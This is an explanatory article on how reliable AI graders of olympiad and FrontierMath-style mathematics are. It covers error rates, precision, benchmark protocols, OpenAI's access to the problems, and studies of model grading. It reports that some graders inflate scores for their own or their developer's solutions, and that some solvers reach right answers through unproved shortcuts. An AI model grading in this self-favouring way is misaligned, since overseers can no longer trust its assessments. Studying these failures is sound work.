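# How reliable are AI graders of hard mathematics? Checking model solutions on FrontierMath-style problems

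## What it means for one model to grade another's mathematics

An AI grader of mathematics is a language model that reads a problem and a proposed solution and judges whether the solution is right. The solution usually comes from another language model, the solver, though one model can do both jobs. Papers on the subject also call the grader a verifier or a judge.

People use such graders because models can now write solutions faster than experts can check them. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems from three leading models of the time. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, took up to 15 minutes per solution. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking all 200 step by step, or about two and a half hours per solution.

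### Answers, written proofs and formal proofs

A final answer is the easiest thing to check. The problem asks for a number, a formula or a matrix, and a program compares the solver's answer with the correct one. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems that the research institute Epoch AI launched in November 2024, uses only answers that a program can compare in this way. Matching text can fail when answers come in freer formats. For example, it would miss that "all real numbers except −4" agrees with a key that reads (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞). *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model to make the comparison. The prompt gives the model the problem, the solution and the correct answer, and tells it not to grade the reasoning. The paper describes the task as mainly matching formats.

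A model can reach the right answer through a bad argument. In an example from Luong and colleagues, the task is to find every strictly increasing function *g* from the real numbers onto the real numbers with *g*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*(*x*) + 20*x*. OpenAI's model o3 tried functions of the form *ax* + *b*, found *g*(*x*) = 5*x*, and declared it the only solution. That is correct, so the attempt would get full marks if graded against an answer key. But it would earn little or nothing in an olympiad, because o3 never ruled out functions of any other form, which was nearly the whole problem.

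To catch this, a grader has to read a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose and decide whether each step follows from what came before and whether the author has justified it in enough detail. There is no exact standard for how much detail is enough, and Luong and colleagues acknowledge that grading such proofs is partly subjective.

A formal proof removes the subjective part of grading. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so that a small program can check every step, down to the axioms. The hard part is getting the proof into that form. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) calls automatic translation from prose brittle. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) points out that formal checking relies on libraries of already formalized mathematics, which people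 maintain by hand.

### What the grader receives and returns

A grader of written proofs needs at least the problem and the solution to be graded. It may also get a reference solution, which is a known correct solution, and a marking scheme, which lists what earns points. Ma and colleagues include a scheme for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. The scheme gives one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, two for a counting argument, two for deducing that a related polynomial has two consecutive zero coefficients, and two for proving that no such polynomial has all its roots real and distinct. A proof with a flaw in that last part cannot score above 5 out of 7, and merely naming theorems earns nothing. A language model wrote all the schemes in their dataset, including this one, and human experts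 judged about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality.

When a grader has these aids, much of the grading is comparison. Open problems have no such aids, so the grader has to assess the mathematics on its own. For this reason, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained their grader in *DeepSeekMath-V2* to work without reference solutions.

What comes back varies a good deal:

- The grader of Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, returns PASS or REJECT. A prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) asks for yes or no with a one-paragraph reason.
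- Ma and colleagues ask for a whole number from 0 to 7, the olympiad scale. Luong and colleagues use the same scale but allow their proof grader only 0, 1, 6 and 7. Shao and colleagues use 0, 0.5 and 1, after a summary of the problems the grader found.
- Pandit and colleagues ask for a verdict on every step, or else for the number of the first wrong step.

Studies also differ in what they count as correct. Under the prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers*, a proof is correct if it would earn at least 5 points out of 7, so a small calculation slip doesn't make it wrong. Pandit and colleagues count a solution as wrong if any step is wrong, and they mark a step wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts separate fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones such as notation slips. The same proof could be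 correct by one group's standard and wrong by another's, so it is risky to compare their error rates without checking what each group counted as correct.

### Two ways to be wrong

A grader's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong solutions it passes, and its false rejection rate is the share of right solutions it rejects. Human experts or an answer key normally determine which solutions are right.

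Luong and colleagues tested their answer-matching grader on 800 answers, of which humans had marked 275 wrong and 525 right. The grader accepted 1 of the 275, a false acceptance rate of 0.4%, and rejected 8 of the 525, a false rejection rate of 1.5%.

Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are right. Unlike either of those rates, it measures how far a user can trust a solution that has passed. Here the grader accepted 518 answers, of which 517 were right, so its precision was 99.8%. Precision matters most for systems that keep drawing new solutions until the grader accepts one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) explains that, with enough redraws, the chance that the accepted solution is right approaches the grader's precision.

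Most papers report these mistakes as "false positives" and "false negatives", but they use the terms in opposite senses. For Lu, Shao, Kong and Nie and their colleagues, a positive is a valid solution, so a wrong solution that gets through is a false positive. Other authors treat the grader as a detector of errors, much as a medical test detects a disease, so a positive is an error found and a wrong solution that gets through is a false *negative*. One of Sun's headings is "False Negatives (Accepting Invalid Proofs)". *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on the use of language models in economic theory, calls the false negative the more dangerous mistake, meaning that the checker fails to break a bad claim. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) also counts accepting a wrong proof as a false negative, but labels it a type-1 error, which in statistics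 usually means a false positive.

Nie and colleagues demand few false negatives, meaning that the grader should reject few correct solutions, but when Sun reports few false negatives, he means that the grader accepted few wrong proofs. The terms "false rejection" and "false acceptance" avoid this confusion. Some papers, including Pandit's and Kong's, instead report a true positive rate and a true negative rate, meaning the grader's accuracy on correct and on wrong solutions. Subtracting these from 100% gives the false rejection rate and the false acceptance rate, respectively.

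### Why the same grader is worth less on harder problems

Suppose a grader checks 1,000 solutions, passing 20% of the wrong ones and rejecting 10% of the right ones. The probability that a solution it passed is right depends heavily on how many of the 1,000 were right.

| Right solutions among 1,000 | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Total accepted | Precision | Accepted solutions per right one |
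|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 540 | 80 | 620 | 87% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 90 | 180 | 270 | 33% | 3 |
| 10 | 9 | 198 | 207 | 4% | 23 |

The grader is the same in every row. When 600 solutions are right, its approval is decent evidence that a solution is right. When only 100 are right, two out of three accepted solutions are wrong, because there are many more wrong solutions for it to accept by mistake. The last column uses a formula from Nie and colleagues to measure the work left for human experts, as the number of accepted solutions they must read for each right one they find.

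In general, if *p* is the share of right solutions, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, then

precision = *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*].

This grader accepts 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones, so its approval multiplies the odds that a solution is right by 90/20, or 4.5. That raises odds of 3 to 2 to almost 7 to 1, but odds of 1 to 9 to only 1 to 2.

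When right solutions are rare, false acceptances lower precision much more than false rejections do. In the batch with 100 right solutions, halving the false rejection rate to 5% raises precision from 33% to about 35%, while halving the false acceptance rate to 10% raises it to 50%. Accuracy is a misleading measure here. The grader makes the correct call on 81% of that batch, but a useless grader that rejected everything would score 90%. Nie and colleagues object to accuracy as a measure for this reason.

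The table holds the two error rates fixed, but in practice they can vary with the solver. All the graders that Pandit and colleagues compared on this point were better at catching mistakes by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three solvers, than mistakes by the other two. A false acceptance rate measured on one solver's work may therefore understate the rate for a stronger solver.

### Checking, solving and independence

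A model might be able to grade a problem that it cannot solve, because solving means searching through many possible approaches, while checking deals with one concrete attempt. *The Future of Facts* (2026) links this idea to the P-versus-NP distinction in computer science, between finding a solution and checking one. The idea applies less well to prose proofs, because they leave out steps, and a grader that could not have supplied a missing step may not notice that it is missing.

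The evidence from 2025 was mixed. Shao and colleagues wrote that models had no advantage in verifying natural-language proofs over generating them, and set out to create one through training. Pandit and colleagues had three models grade their own solutions and found that, on nearly all problems, each model graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is a lower bar than it sounds, because a grader that accepts every step agrees with the experts on exactly the steps the solver got right, so it matches the solver's score without checking anything.

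In a self-check, a model grades its own work. A model family is a developer's line of models, such as Llama or Qwen, that share training data, methods or ancestry. In a same-family check, the grader is another model from the solver's family, and in a cross-family check it comes from a different family. Lu and colleagues define families more narrowly, separating base models, which have had only their initial training on text, from the post-trained versions that developers make from them. Some of their cross-family pairs would therefore count as same-family under the usual definition.

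A grader's model family matters because it can affect whether the grader's checks are independent. A check is independent if it is no more likely to miss an error because the solver or an earlier checker missed it. We can return to the batch with 100 right solutions and accept only what two graders both pass, each with the error rates above. If all their mistakes are independent, 36 of the wrong solutions (4%) and 81 of the right ones pass both graders, and precision rises from 33% to 69%. If the second grader makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the pair accepts the same 270 solutions as before, and precision stays at 33%.

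*Theorist Toolbox* describes how this can happen in practice: if the model that proposes a proof and the model that checks it both accept the same false lemma, the checker misses the error. Models from different developers could also share such an error, for instance if both learned it from the same textbook. A cross-family check is therefore not guaranteed to be independent, and only measurement can show how close to independent it is.

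## From November 2024, FrontierMath asks for answers that a program can check

FrontierMath needs no AI grader, because a program can check the answer to every problem against a known one. Epoch AI built it with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, olympiad question writers and Fields medallists. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes hundreds of original problems that typically take a specialist hours or days. Leading models scored over 90% on the popular mathematics tests of the time, but none of the six that Epoch tested solved more than 2% of the FrontierMath problems.

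Each answer is a definite mathematical object, such as an integer, a matrix, or a formula that SymPy, a Python library for algebra, can represent. One sample problem asks for a polynomial of degree 19 with a particular structure.

The problems also have to be new and unpublished, so that they cannot have been in a model's training data. They must be "guessproof" too, with large numbers or complicated objects as answers, so that a model should have less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly without doing the mathematics. Expert reviewers check each problem for mistakes, ambiguities, and shortcuts that would make the answer easier to guess. When Epoch had a random sample reviewed a second time, about 1 problem in 20 needed a correction.

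### How a model submits an answer

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the current protocol. The model receives the problem and the type of answer expected. It can reason at length and run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time, with libraries for algebra, number theory and graphs. It then submits a Python function called answer(), which takes no input and must return the answer within 30 seconds. For an integer, the function can be a single line that returns the number. The model scores one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong or missing one.

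The prompt specifies the type of answer, so FrontierMath avoids most of the formatting problems that led Luong and colleagues to use a language model to match answers.

The model has a budget of 1,000,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Once it has used 660,000, it has to submit an answer in its next message. Epoch AI raised the budget tenfold in November 2025 because models increasingly ran out of tokens, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

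The prompt also includes instructions for the model to explain its reasoning and verify that its answer meets all the problem's requirements, but neither the explanation nor the check affects the score.

Epoch sometimes departs from this procedure. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes how, in October 2025, its staff gave the problems to GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy through their web apps and graded the answers by hand. Those models could search the web, which Epoch allows because the problems are not public.

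### The four tiers

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as running from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suitable for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4, which came later, as research-level mathematics. Scientific American reported that by April 2025 Elliot Glazer, the mathematician Epoch had hired to work on the benchmark, had found that OpenAI's o4-mini could solve around 20% of the questions. He then moved on to a harder set.

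Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the Tier 4 problems. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, each contributor spent some weeks on a small research project in their own field and then condensed the result into a question that a program could check. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%.

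The first full version had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. The current version has 295 and 43. Epoch has published ten problems from the lower tiers and two from Tier 4, and its scores cover only the unpublished problems. Tier 4 scores therefore used 48 problems until June 2026 and have used 41 since.

### OpenAI's funding and access

OpenAI commissioned and owns the original 300 problems, and it has most of the solutions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch acknowledged that many contributing mathematicians had not known about the funding. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote that it should have pushed harder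 for permission to be open about the partnership from the start, particularly with the mathematicians.

A program that compares answers cannot distinguish a model that worked out the answer from one that learned it in training, so Epoch withholds some problems and solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, for the first version, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems, with solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20 entirely.

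OpenAI's models did worse on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see than on those it could not, which is the opposite of what we would expect if access to the solutions had helped them. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 it could not. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 25% and 55% on the same two groups. In Tiers 1 to 3, scores were higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had (52%) than on the rest (42%), but the difference was not statistically significant. These results are evidence against large-scale memorization, but with only 53 withheld solutions in the lower tiers, the comparison could miss a modest advantage.

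### Right answers with unsound reasoning

A right answer earns the point whatever argument led to it. The paper that accompanied the benchmark's launch acknowledged this. Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* quotes the paper's example, a problem whose answer could be guessed accurately from a few simple simulations, without any deeper understanding. The paper's authors argued that such guessing could not work on the great majority of problems, because the models scored so low.

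The design rules out blind luck as the explanation for a good score. If a model guessed on all 41 of today's private Tier 4 problems, with a 1% chance on each, it would get 0.4 right on average, and the chance of getting three or more would be below 1%. But if a model computes small cases and extrapolates the pattern, its chance of being right can be far above 1%. The authors' reply also depended on scores staying low. By October 2025 models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. At that level, only reading the solutions can show how many rest on a sound argument.

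For *Beyond benchmark scores*, Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025) had 14 mathematicians read 29 reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3-mini-high. A reasoning trace is the text the model produces while working on a problem. Thirteen of the traces ended in a right answer. In one of these, the model arrived at a correct conjecture informally and used it to get the answer without trying to prove it. Ho and colleagues call this "cheesing". It happened in a substantial minority of the right answers, but in most of them the model solved the problem as intended. About 75% of the 29 traces contained hallucinations, often misremembered terms or formulas. These shares are only a rough guide, because the sample is small and covers one early model, and OpenAI ran the tests and supplied the traces.

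The scoring can also give too little credit for reasoning. The mathematician who wrote a problem about partitions found that o3-mini-high had done everything except add up a series of outputs at the end. The attempt scored zero, as it would have if the model had made no progress.

A model loses no credit for relying on an unproved assumption if the assumption is true. According to 量子位, models had solved only three Tier 4 problems when the tier was launched, and all three solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but not properly justified. If the assumption is false, the answer will usually be wrong and the program will reject it. One problem was still unsolved in January 2026, and its author thought models kept failing on it because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. He had tried to prove it in his own research and found that the truth was subtler.

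Epoch AI collected other problem authors' comments on GPT-5.2's solutions, which were mostly favourable. The number theorist Ken Ono liked a solution to his problem overall but found the written explanation somewhat lacking in rigour. A marker of written proofs might have deducted points for that. Jay Pantone, who works in combinatorics, judged the solutions to two of his problems valid, but both used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Joel Hass, a topologist, responded to a correct answer by suggesting a harder version of his problem, which GPT-5.2 Pro also solved.

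A shortcut can be mathematically valid. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem after apparently finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Using the literature like this is ordinary research practice, but it makes the problem easier than its author meant it to be, so the score is weaker evidence that the model can do the work itself.

### Do short answers test the same skills as proofs?

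A high score may also be a poor measure of how well a model writes proofs, even if all its reasoning is sound. In school contests that ask for an integer, a well-practised student often sees the main idea at once, and the hard part is calculating correctly in the time allowed. Proof problems more often require an idea that the student has not seen before. Contest organizers could in principle write a problem that needs such an idea and has a number as its answer, but they find this hard in practice.

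FrontierMath was meant to consist of problems of that kind, but some evidence suggests that it only partly does. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes that model's record score as progress on short-answer problems that need deep background knowledge and precise computation. One mathematician in the study by Ho and colleagues suggested that AI might find it easier to count the points on a complicated curve over a large finite field than to solve an olympiad problem for 13-year-olds that needs a new idea.

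This doesn't make the scores wrong, but readers can't infer from them how often a model's written proofs would be correct. A program can check that only if the model has to write the whole proof in a language such as Lean, as Epoch's later benchmark requires. Burnham introduced that benchmark in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*.

### When the program or the problem is wrong

Comparing answers by program removes the grader's judgement, but people still have to write the program, the problem and the answer key, and any of these can contain errors. Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems while evaluating GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026.

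On one of them, the grading program had rejected correct answers. Epoch still had the models' answers, so it graded them again and found that GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 at three reasoning-length settings (medium, high and xhigh) had solved the problem.

The statement of the other problem was wrong. Regrading could not fix this, because the models had worked on a different question from the one the author intended. Epoch corrected the statement and retested every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 (high) solved the corrected problem. Each of the 48 problems in the set was worth 2.1 percentage points, so the two faults together had lowered each of these models' scores by about 4 points.

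At the same time, Epoch corrected the statement of a public problem from the lower tiers. Several models had correctly answered the question as written, with 281718171540, but the answer key was for the question the author had meant to ask. Several models are unlikely to give the same 12-digit number by chance, so this kind of agreement is a useful sign that the key or the statement may be wrong.

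Technical failures also lower scores. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro on Tier 4, 3 of the 48 attempts failed because of errors in the connection to Google's servers, even after at least ten retries. Epoch counted these attempts as wrong. The model scored 19%, but would have scored 25% if it had solved all three.

All of these are false rejections, and they were only a small part of the benchmark's errors. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version that Epoch released in June 2026 fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

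### Scores near the ceiling

By September 2026 the best models had solved nearly all of Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the following scores on the corrected version. The last column converts each score into the number of problems solved out of 41.

| Model | Developer | Score | Problems solved (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 97.6% | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 87.8% | 36 |
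| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 87.8% | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 83.0% | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 73.2% | 30 |

OpenAI took each model's best result across its reasoning effort settings. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, so the comparison is not independent. 量子位 reports 90.2% for Claude Fable 5, which differs from OpenAI's figure by one problem.

Astra also solved the only Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Pantone, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had always looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to his own. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new models released that month by the three companies whose models led in 2026, but a new model can beat Astra's score on this test by at most one problem.

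A single grading error still moves a score by about 2.4 percentage points, but near 100% such errors can explain more of the remaining gap. Suppose the answer keys to 2 of the 41 problems are wrong, so that a right answer to either earns nothing. A model able to solve 30% of the problems would fail about 29 and lose credit for another 0.6 on average because of the wrong keys, which would account for 2% of its lost score. A model able to solve 95% would fail about 2 and lose credit for another 1.9 on average, so the wrong keys would account for almost half of its lost score.

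Models have now solved every problem at least once, which is some evidence that the answer keys are correct. A model's answer is unlikely to match the author's by chance if the answer is a large number, so a match is evidence that both are right. It is weaker evidence if the author and the model could have made the same plausible but false assumption. If they did, the program would accept a wrong answer, and the match would make the faulty key look correct.

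## In 2025, models start to grade written competition proofs

Some models give valid proofs for their right answers much more often than others do. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Open Proof Corpus* on 112 competition problems with final answers. Experts read the solutions that ended in the right answer and counted only those with a valid proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had found similar numbers of right answers, but under this stricter rule Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

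In 2025 several groups tested whether models could grade written competition proofs in place of experts. Nearly all the graders below are models from that year, so their error rates may not apply to newer models.

### Human and automatic grades on the 2025 USA olympiad

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, had eleven models attempt each of the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad four times. Two experts independently marked every attempt from 0 to 7, so the maximum score across the six problems was 42. The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6, and seven of the eleven averaged 2.0 or less.

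The researchers then had o4-mini, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini grade the same attempts. Each grader received the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a marked attempt. The table shows the average total for six of the solvers and for all eleven together.

| Solver | Experts | o4-mini as grader | Claude 3.7 as grader | o3-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 15.2 | 18.4 |
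| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.3 | 19.6 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 23.3 | 21.3 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 18.4 | 19.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 18.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 17.1 | 19.5 |
| Average of all eleven | 4.6 | 9.4 | 17.5 | 18.7 |

o3-mini gave its own solutions about 22 times as many points as the experts did. It also put QwQ first, a model that the experts had placed near the bottom. Petrov and colleagues suspect that QwQ scored well because it wrote simpler attempts, which an automatic grader can follow more easily, and that two other models lost points for chaotic presentation. If so, o3-mini was partly grading how the solutions were written.

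o4-mini came much closer to the experts, but it favoured solutions from OpenAI, its own developer. For the four OpenAI solvers its totals were on average 8.5 points above the experts', and for the other seven they were 2.8 points above. The paper's own statistical test put the advantage at 41.3% more points. o3-mini is also an OpenAI model and showed no such preference, so a grader doesn't always favour its own family. With only six problems, these figures are rough.

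### Right or wrong: the Open Proof Corpus

Models did better when they only had to decide whether a proof was correct. The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 problems, mostly from school olympiads. Thirteen judges labelled each proof correct or incorrect over four weeks. All of them had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stages of their country's selection for it. The judges marked 43% of the proofs correct.

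Two judges read about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. Dekoninck and colleagues use this to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. If each judge errs independently with probability *p*, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904,

which gives *p* ≈ 5%. Most of the disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. The independence assumption is therefore doubtful: if some errors are hard for everyone to see, both judges will sometimes miss the same one, and the true error rate will be above 5%.

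The researchers tested graders on 292 of the proofs, of which 36% were correct. GPT-5 agreed with the human label on 89.3% of them in a single run and 90.8% by majority verdict over five runs. In single runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 85.4%, o3 83.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 70.6%. GPT-4.1 reached 61.4%, below the 64% a grader would get by rejecting every proof.

Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that the best models judge proofs as well as people do. The human and model figures both measure agreement with a human label, so in that respect the comparison is fair. But the human figure comes from a different set of proofs, and GPT-5's result, based on only 292 proofs, has a margin of error of about ±3.5 percentage points.

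Accuracy also doesn't distinguish false acceptances from false rejections. GPT-5's 89.3% accuracy corresponds to about 31 wrong verdicts. If all of them were false acceptances, its false acceptance rate was 17% (31 of the 187 wrong proofs) and its precision was 77%. If all were false rejections, its precision was 100%.

A grader also can't rely on incorrect solutions being marked as failures. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model had not solved the problem, and o3 wrote 109 of those. Three of the four models tested on their own proofs graded them less accurately than other models' proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, graded 79.4% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 91.6% of o3's.

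### Google's IMO-Bench

The answer-matching grader that accepted only 1 of 275 wrong answers is part of IMO-Bench, a set of tests from Google DeepMind. Luong and colleagues also included two tests that involve proofs. In IMO-ProofBench, models try to prove 60 olympiad-style results, half basic and half advanced. In IMO-GradingBench, models grade 1,000 existing solutions to the advanced problems.

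The 1,000 solutions come from internal models that Google evaluated while preparing for the 2025 IMO. Each is paired with its problem and a grade from 0 to 7 given by human experts. To reduce noise, the benchmark groups the grades into four categories: correct (7), almost correct (4 to 6), partially correct (1 to 3) and incorrect (0). Each category has roughly the same number of solutions, so random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time.

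Luong and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a grader in two ways. For IMO-ProofBench, they gave it the problem, the solution, a reference solution and marking guidelines for that problem. They instructed it to study the reference first, then verify every step, then assess how much real progress the solution makes. They also warned it about solutions that "pretend" to be correct. For IMO-GradingBench, they gave it only the problem and the solution, and asked for an analysis ending in one of the four category names.

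With the reference and guidelines, Gemini 2.5 Pro's results look very good. Its average grades for 14 models had a correlation of 0.96 with the experts' averages on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. (A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they show no linear trend.) For 170 of Google's internal systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

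On IMO-GradingBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right category for only 44.3% of the solutions. Of the five models tested, o3 did so most often, at 54.0%. The version of Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal standard at the IMO chose the right category for 50.2%, but its average error was the smallest of the five, at 18.4% of the scale, or about 1.3 points out of 7.

### Why a high correlation can hide wrong verdicts

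Part of the gap comes from the missing reference solution and guidelines. The rest arises because each correlation compares models' average grades, and averaging over 30 problems cancels out most of the grader's random errors.

Suppose that the grader's errors on single proofs are random, with a standard deviation of 2 points. About a third of its grades would then be more than 2 points off, which is enough to turn a failed proof into one with substantial credit. But the error in a model's average over 30 proofs would have a standard deviation of only 2/√30, or about 0.37 points. If the models' true averages have a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation would be

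1/√(1 + 0.37²) ≈ 0.94.

A spread of 1 point is realistic here, because the experts' average scores on the advanced problems ranged from 0.2 to 4.6 out of 7. So a grader could be unreliable on individual proofs and still achieve the correlations that Luong and colleagues report.

Correlation is also unaffected by any error that is the same for every model. If a grader added one point to each model's average, the correlation would still be 1. This matters because Luong and colleagues found that their proof grader tended to score proofs too high.

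The grader is therefore more useful for ranking models than for deciding whether a particular proof is right. Luong and colleagues recommend using it alongside human verification when individual grades matter, and they used expert graders for all their main results.

Two of their examples show how single verdicts go wrong. In the first, positive numbers satisfy 2(*x* + *y* + *z* + *t*) ≥ *xyzt*, and the task is to prove that *x*² + *y*² + *z*² + *t*² ≥ *xyzt*. The solution correctly stated that *x* + *y* + *z* + *t* is at least four times the fourth root of *xyzt*. It then replaced the sum in the first inequality with this smaller quantity and concluded that eight times the fourth root of *xyzt* is at least *xyzt*. This step is invalid because knowing that *A* ≥ *B* and *A* ≥ *C* doesn't establish that *B* ≥ *C*. For the numbers 10, 2, 1 and 1, twice the sum is 28, which exceeds the product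 of 20, but eight times the fourth root of 20 is only about 16.9. The experts gave the solution 0, while the grader accepted the substitution as correct.

The second example is a geometry proof that took a completely different route from the reference solution. Its main lemma was false as written because it left out a condition, but the lemma was easy to prove once the condition was added, and nothing else was missing. The human grader gave the proof 6 out of 7, while the automatic grader gave it 0 because the lemma was false. A strict reader could defend the 0 in this case.

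### ProofBench and the effect of a marking scheme

Ma and colleagues built ProofBench, which is separate from Google's IMO-ProofBench, to find out what makes a grader more accurate. They collected 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, including the IMO and the Putnam, a contest for university students. o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a solution to every problem, and five experts marked the 435 solutions from 0 to 7. When more than one expert marked a solution, their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

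The main measure is mean absolute error, the average distance between the grader's score and the expert's. If experts give four solutions 7, 3, 1 and 0, and a grader gives them 6, 3, 3 and 1, the distances are 1, 0, 2 and 1, so the mean absolute error is 1. The best grader in the study, ProofGrader, had an error of 0.926. An average of about one point can come from many small errors or a few large ones. For example, a grader that marked seven solutions perfectly and gave the full 7 points to an eighth that deserved 0 would have an error of 0.875.

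The next table shows the mean absolute error of six models when they graded each solution once, with different aids.

| Grader | No aids | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
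| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

A marking scheme alone reduced grading error by 36% to 54%, depending on the model, while a reference solution alone reduced it by 4% to 21%. Adding the reference solution to the marking scheme helped only o3 and made the other five models worse, some slightly and some clearly.

Ma and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the aids. That is true if the comparison includes GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Among the other five models, the errors with a marking scheme differ by at most 0.28 points, while adding the scheme reduced each model's error by at least 0.6 points.

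The instructions made a smaller difference. A flexible prompt, like one in *Scaling Generative Verifiers*, lets the grader treat the marking scheme as advice and accept other methods of proof. A strict prompt, like one in *QED-Nano* (2026), requires the grader to follow the scheme. o3 did better with the flexible prompt (0.96 against 1.10), but Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better with the strict one. Asking a model to reflect on its first assessment before giving a final verdict brought little or no improvement.

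ProofGrader runs o3 five times with both aids and the flexible prompt, then takes the median of the five scores. This reduced the error from an average of 0.981 for a single run to 0.926. We would expect such a small gain if the five runs mostly repeat the same mistakes, since a median removes only the errors that vary from run to run.

### What the marking scheme adds

The aids may help because a marking scheme makes it easier to judge how far an unfinished proof has got. Without aids, o3 overscored proofs that experts had given 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. For proofs that experts had given 5 to 7 points, the aids raised o3's scores by an average of 0.8 points.

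A second explanation is that the scheme gives the grader the experts' marking conventions. The experts had used the same scheme, and two competent people can divide seven points differently while agreeing about the mathematics. To test this, Ma and colleagues replaced the scheme with another that a model had written for the same problem. The grader's accuracy fell, even when the same model had written both schemes from the same prompt. At least some of the improvement therefore comes from sharing the experts' conventions, so it is weak evidence that the grader became better at finding errors.

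The Open Proof Corpus somewhat supports this reading. Its graders returned only right or wrong, so they had no points to divide. Giving them the official solution changed their accuracy by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. But Dekoninck and colleagues didn't test a marking scheme, so the two studies don't settle how much one would help with right-or-wrong verdicts.

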